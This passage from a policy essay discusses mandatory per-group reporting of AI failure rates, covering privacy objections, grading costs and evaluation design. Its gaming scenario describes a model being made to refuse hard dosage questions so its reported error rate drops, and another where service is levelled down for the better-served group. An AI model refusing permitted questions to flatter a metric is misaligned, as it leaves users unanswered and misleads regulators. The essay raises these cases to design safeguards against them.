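Developers can object that reporting by group would force them to collect sensitive data about their users. Some privacy regulators and campaigners have similar worries. In an opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus, the EU's data protection authorities listed wider use of sensitive data to detect bias among their main concerns, according to an article on Mondaq. After lawmakers agreed on the final text, the digital rights group EDRi wrote in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the text weakened or complicated the safeguards for such data.

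This argument is good against making every developer record its users' race and politics, but weak against breakdowns in general. Many breakdowns, such as those by language or by the political slant of the prompt, need no new personal data. For more sensitive traits, a law could require a panel of consenting volunteers.

The cost of grading depends on how common the failure is. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 graded answers per group, or 13,680 for 12 languages. If an expert needs three minutes per answer and earns $60 an hour, the grading costs about $41,000. That is a trivial expense for OpenAI but not for a small company with one product. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on smaller companies, as the EU did in the AI Act by letting them submit simplified technical documents.

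The objection is stronger for very rare failures, because comparing just two groups can take hundreds of thousands of graded conversations. A regulator could instead ask for failure rates within the relevant conversations, or for several years of data combined.

Developers might also game whatever measure a law required. Suppose a model gives wrong doses in 12 of 300 answers to Spanish speakers, or 4%. The developer could make it refuse 60 of the hardest questions, including 8 it would have got wrong. Its error rate would fall to 1.7% (4 of 240), but a fifth of the Spanish speakers' questions would go unanswered. The report should therefore include refusals as well as wrong answers for each group.

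A developer could also close a gap by making the product worse for the better-served group. Imana and colleagues found this kind of levelling down in Meta's ad delivery. A regulator that looks only at the gap would count such a change as an improvement, so it also needs each group's rate. Secret test questions would be harder for developers to prepare for. If an evaluator drew the sample of conversations after the reporting period ended, developers would have less chance to select which ones it included.

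The incentive to avoid looking for gaps is harder to remove. Whatever a company finds could become evidence in a lawsuit, so its lawyers may prefer that it not look. A fixed list of required groups would make companies look for gaps affecting those groups, but might discourage them from checking others. One option is to let companies report the results of wider searches to the regulator in confidence, with a deadline for fixing any serious gap. The regulator would then learn about more problems, though the public would learn less.
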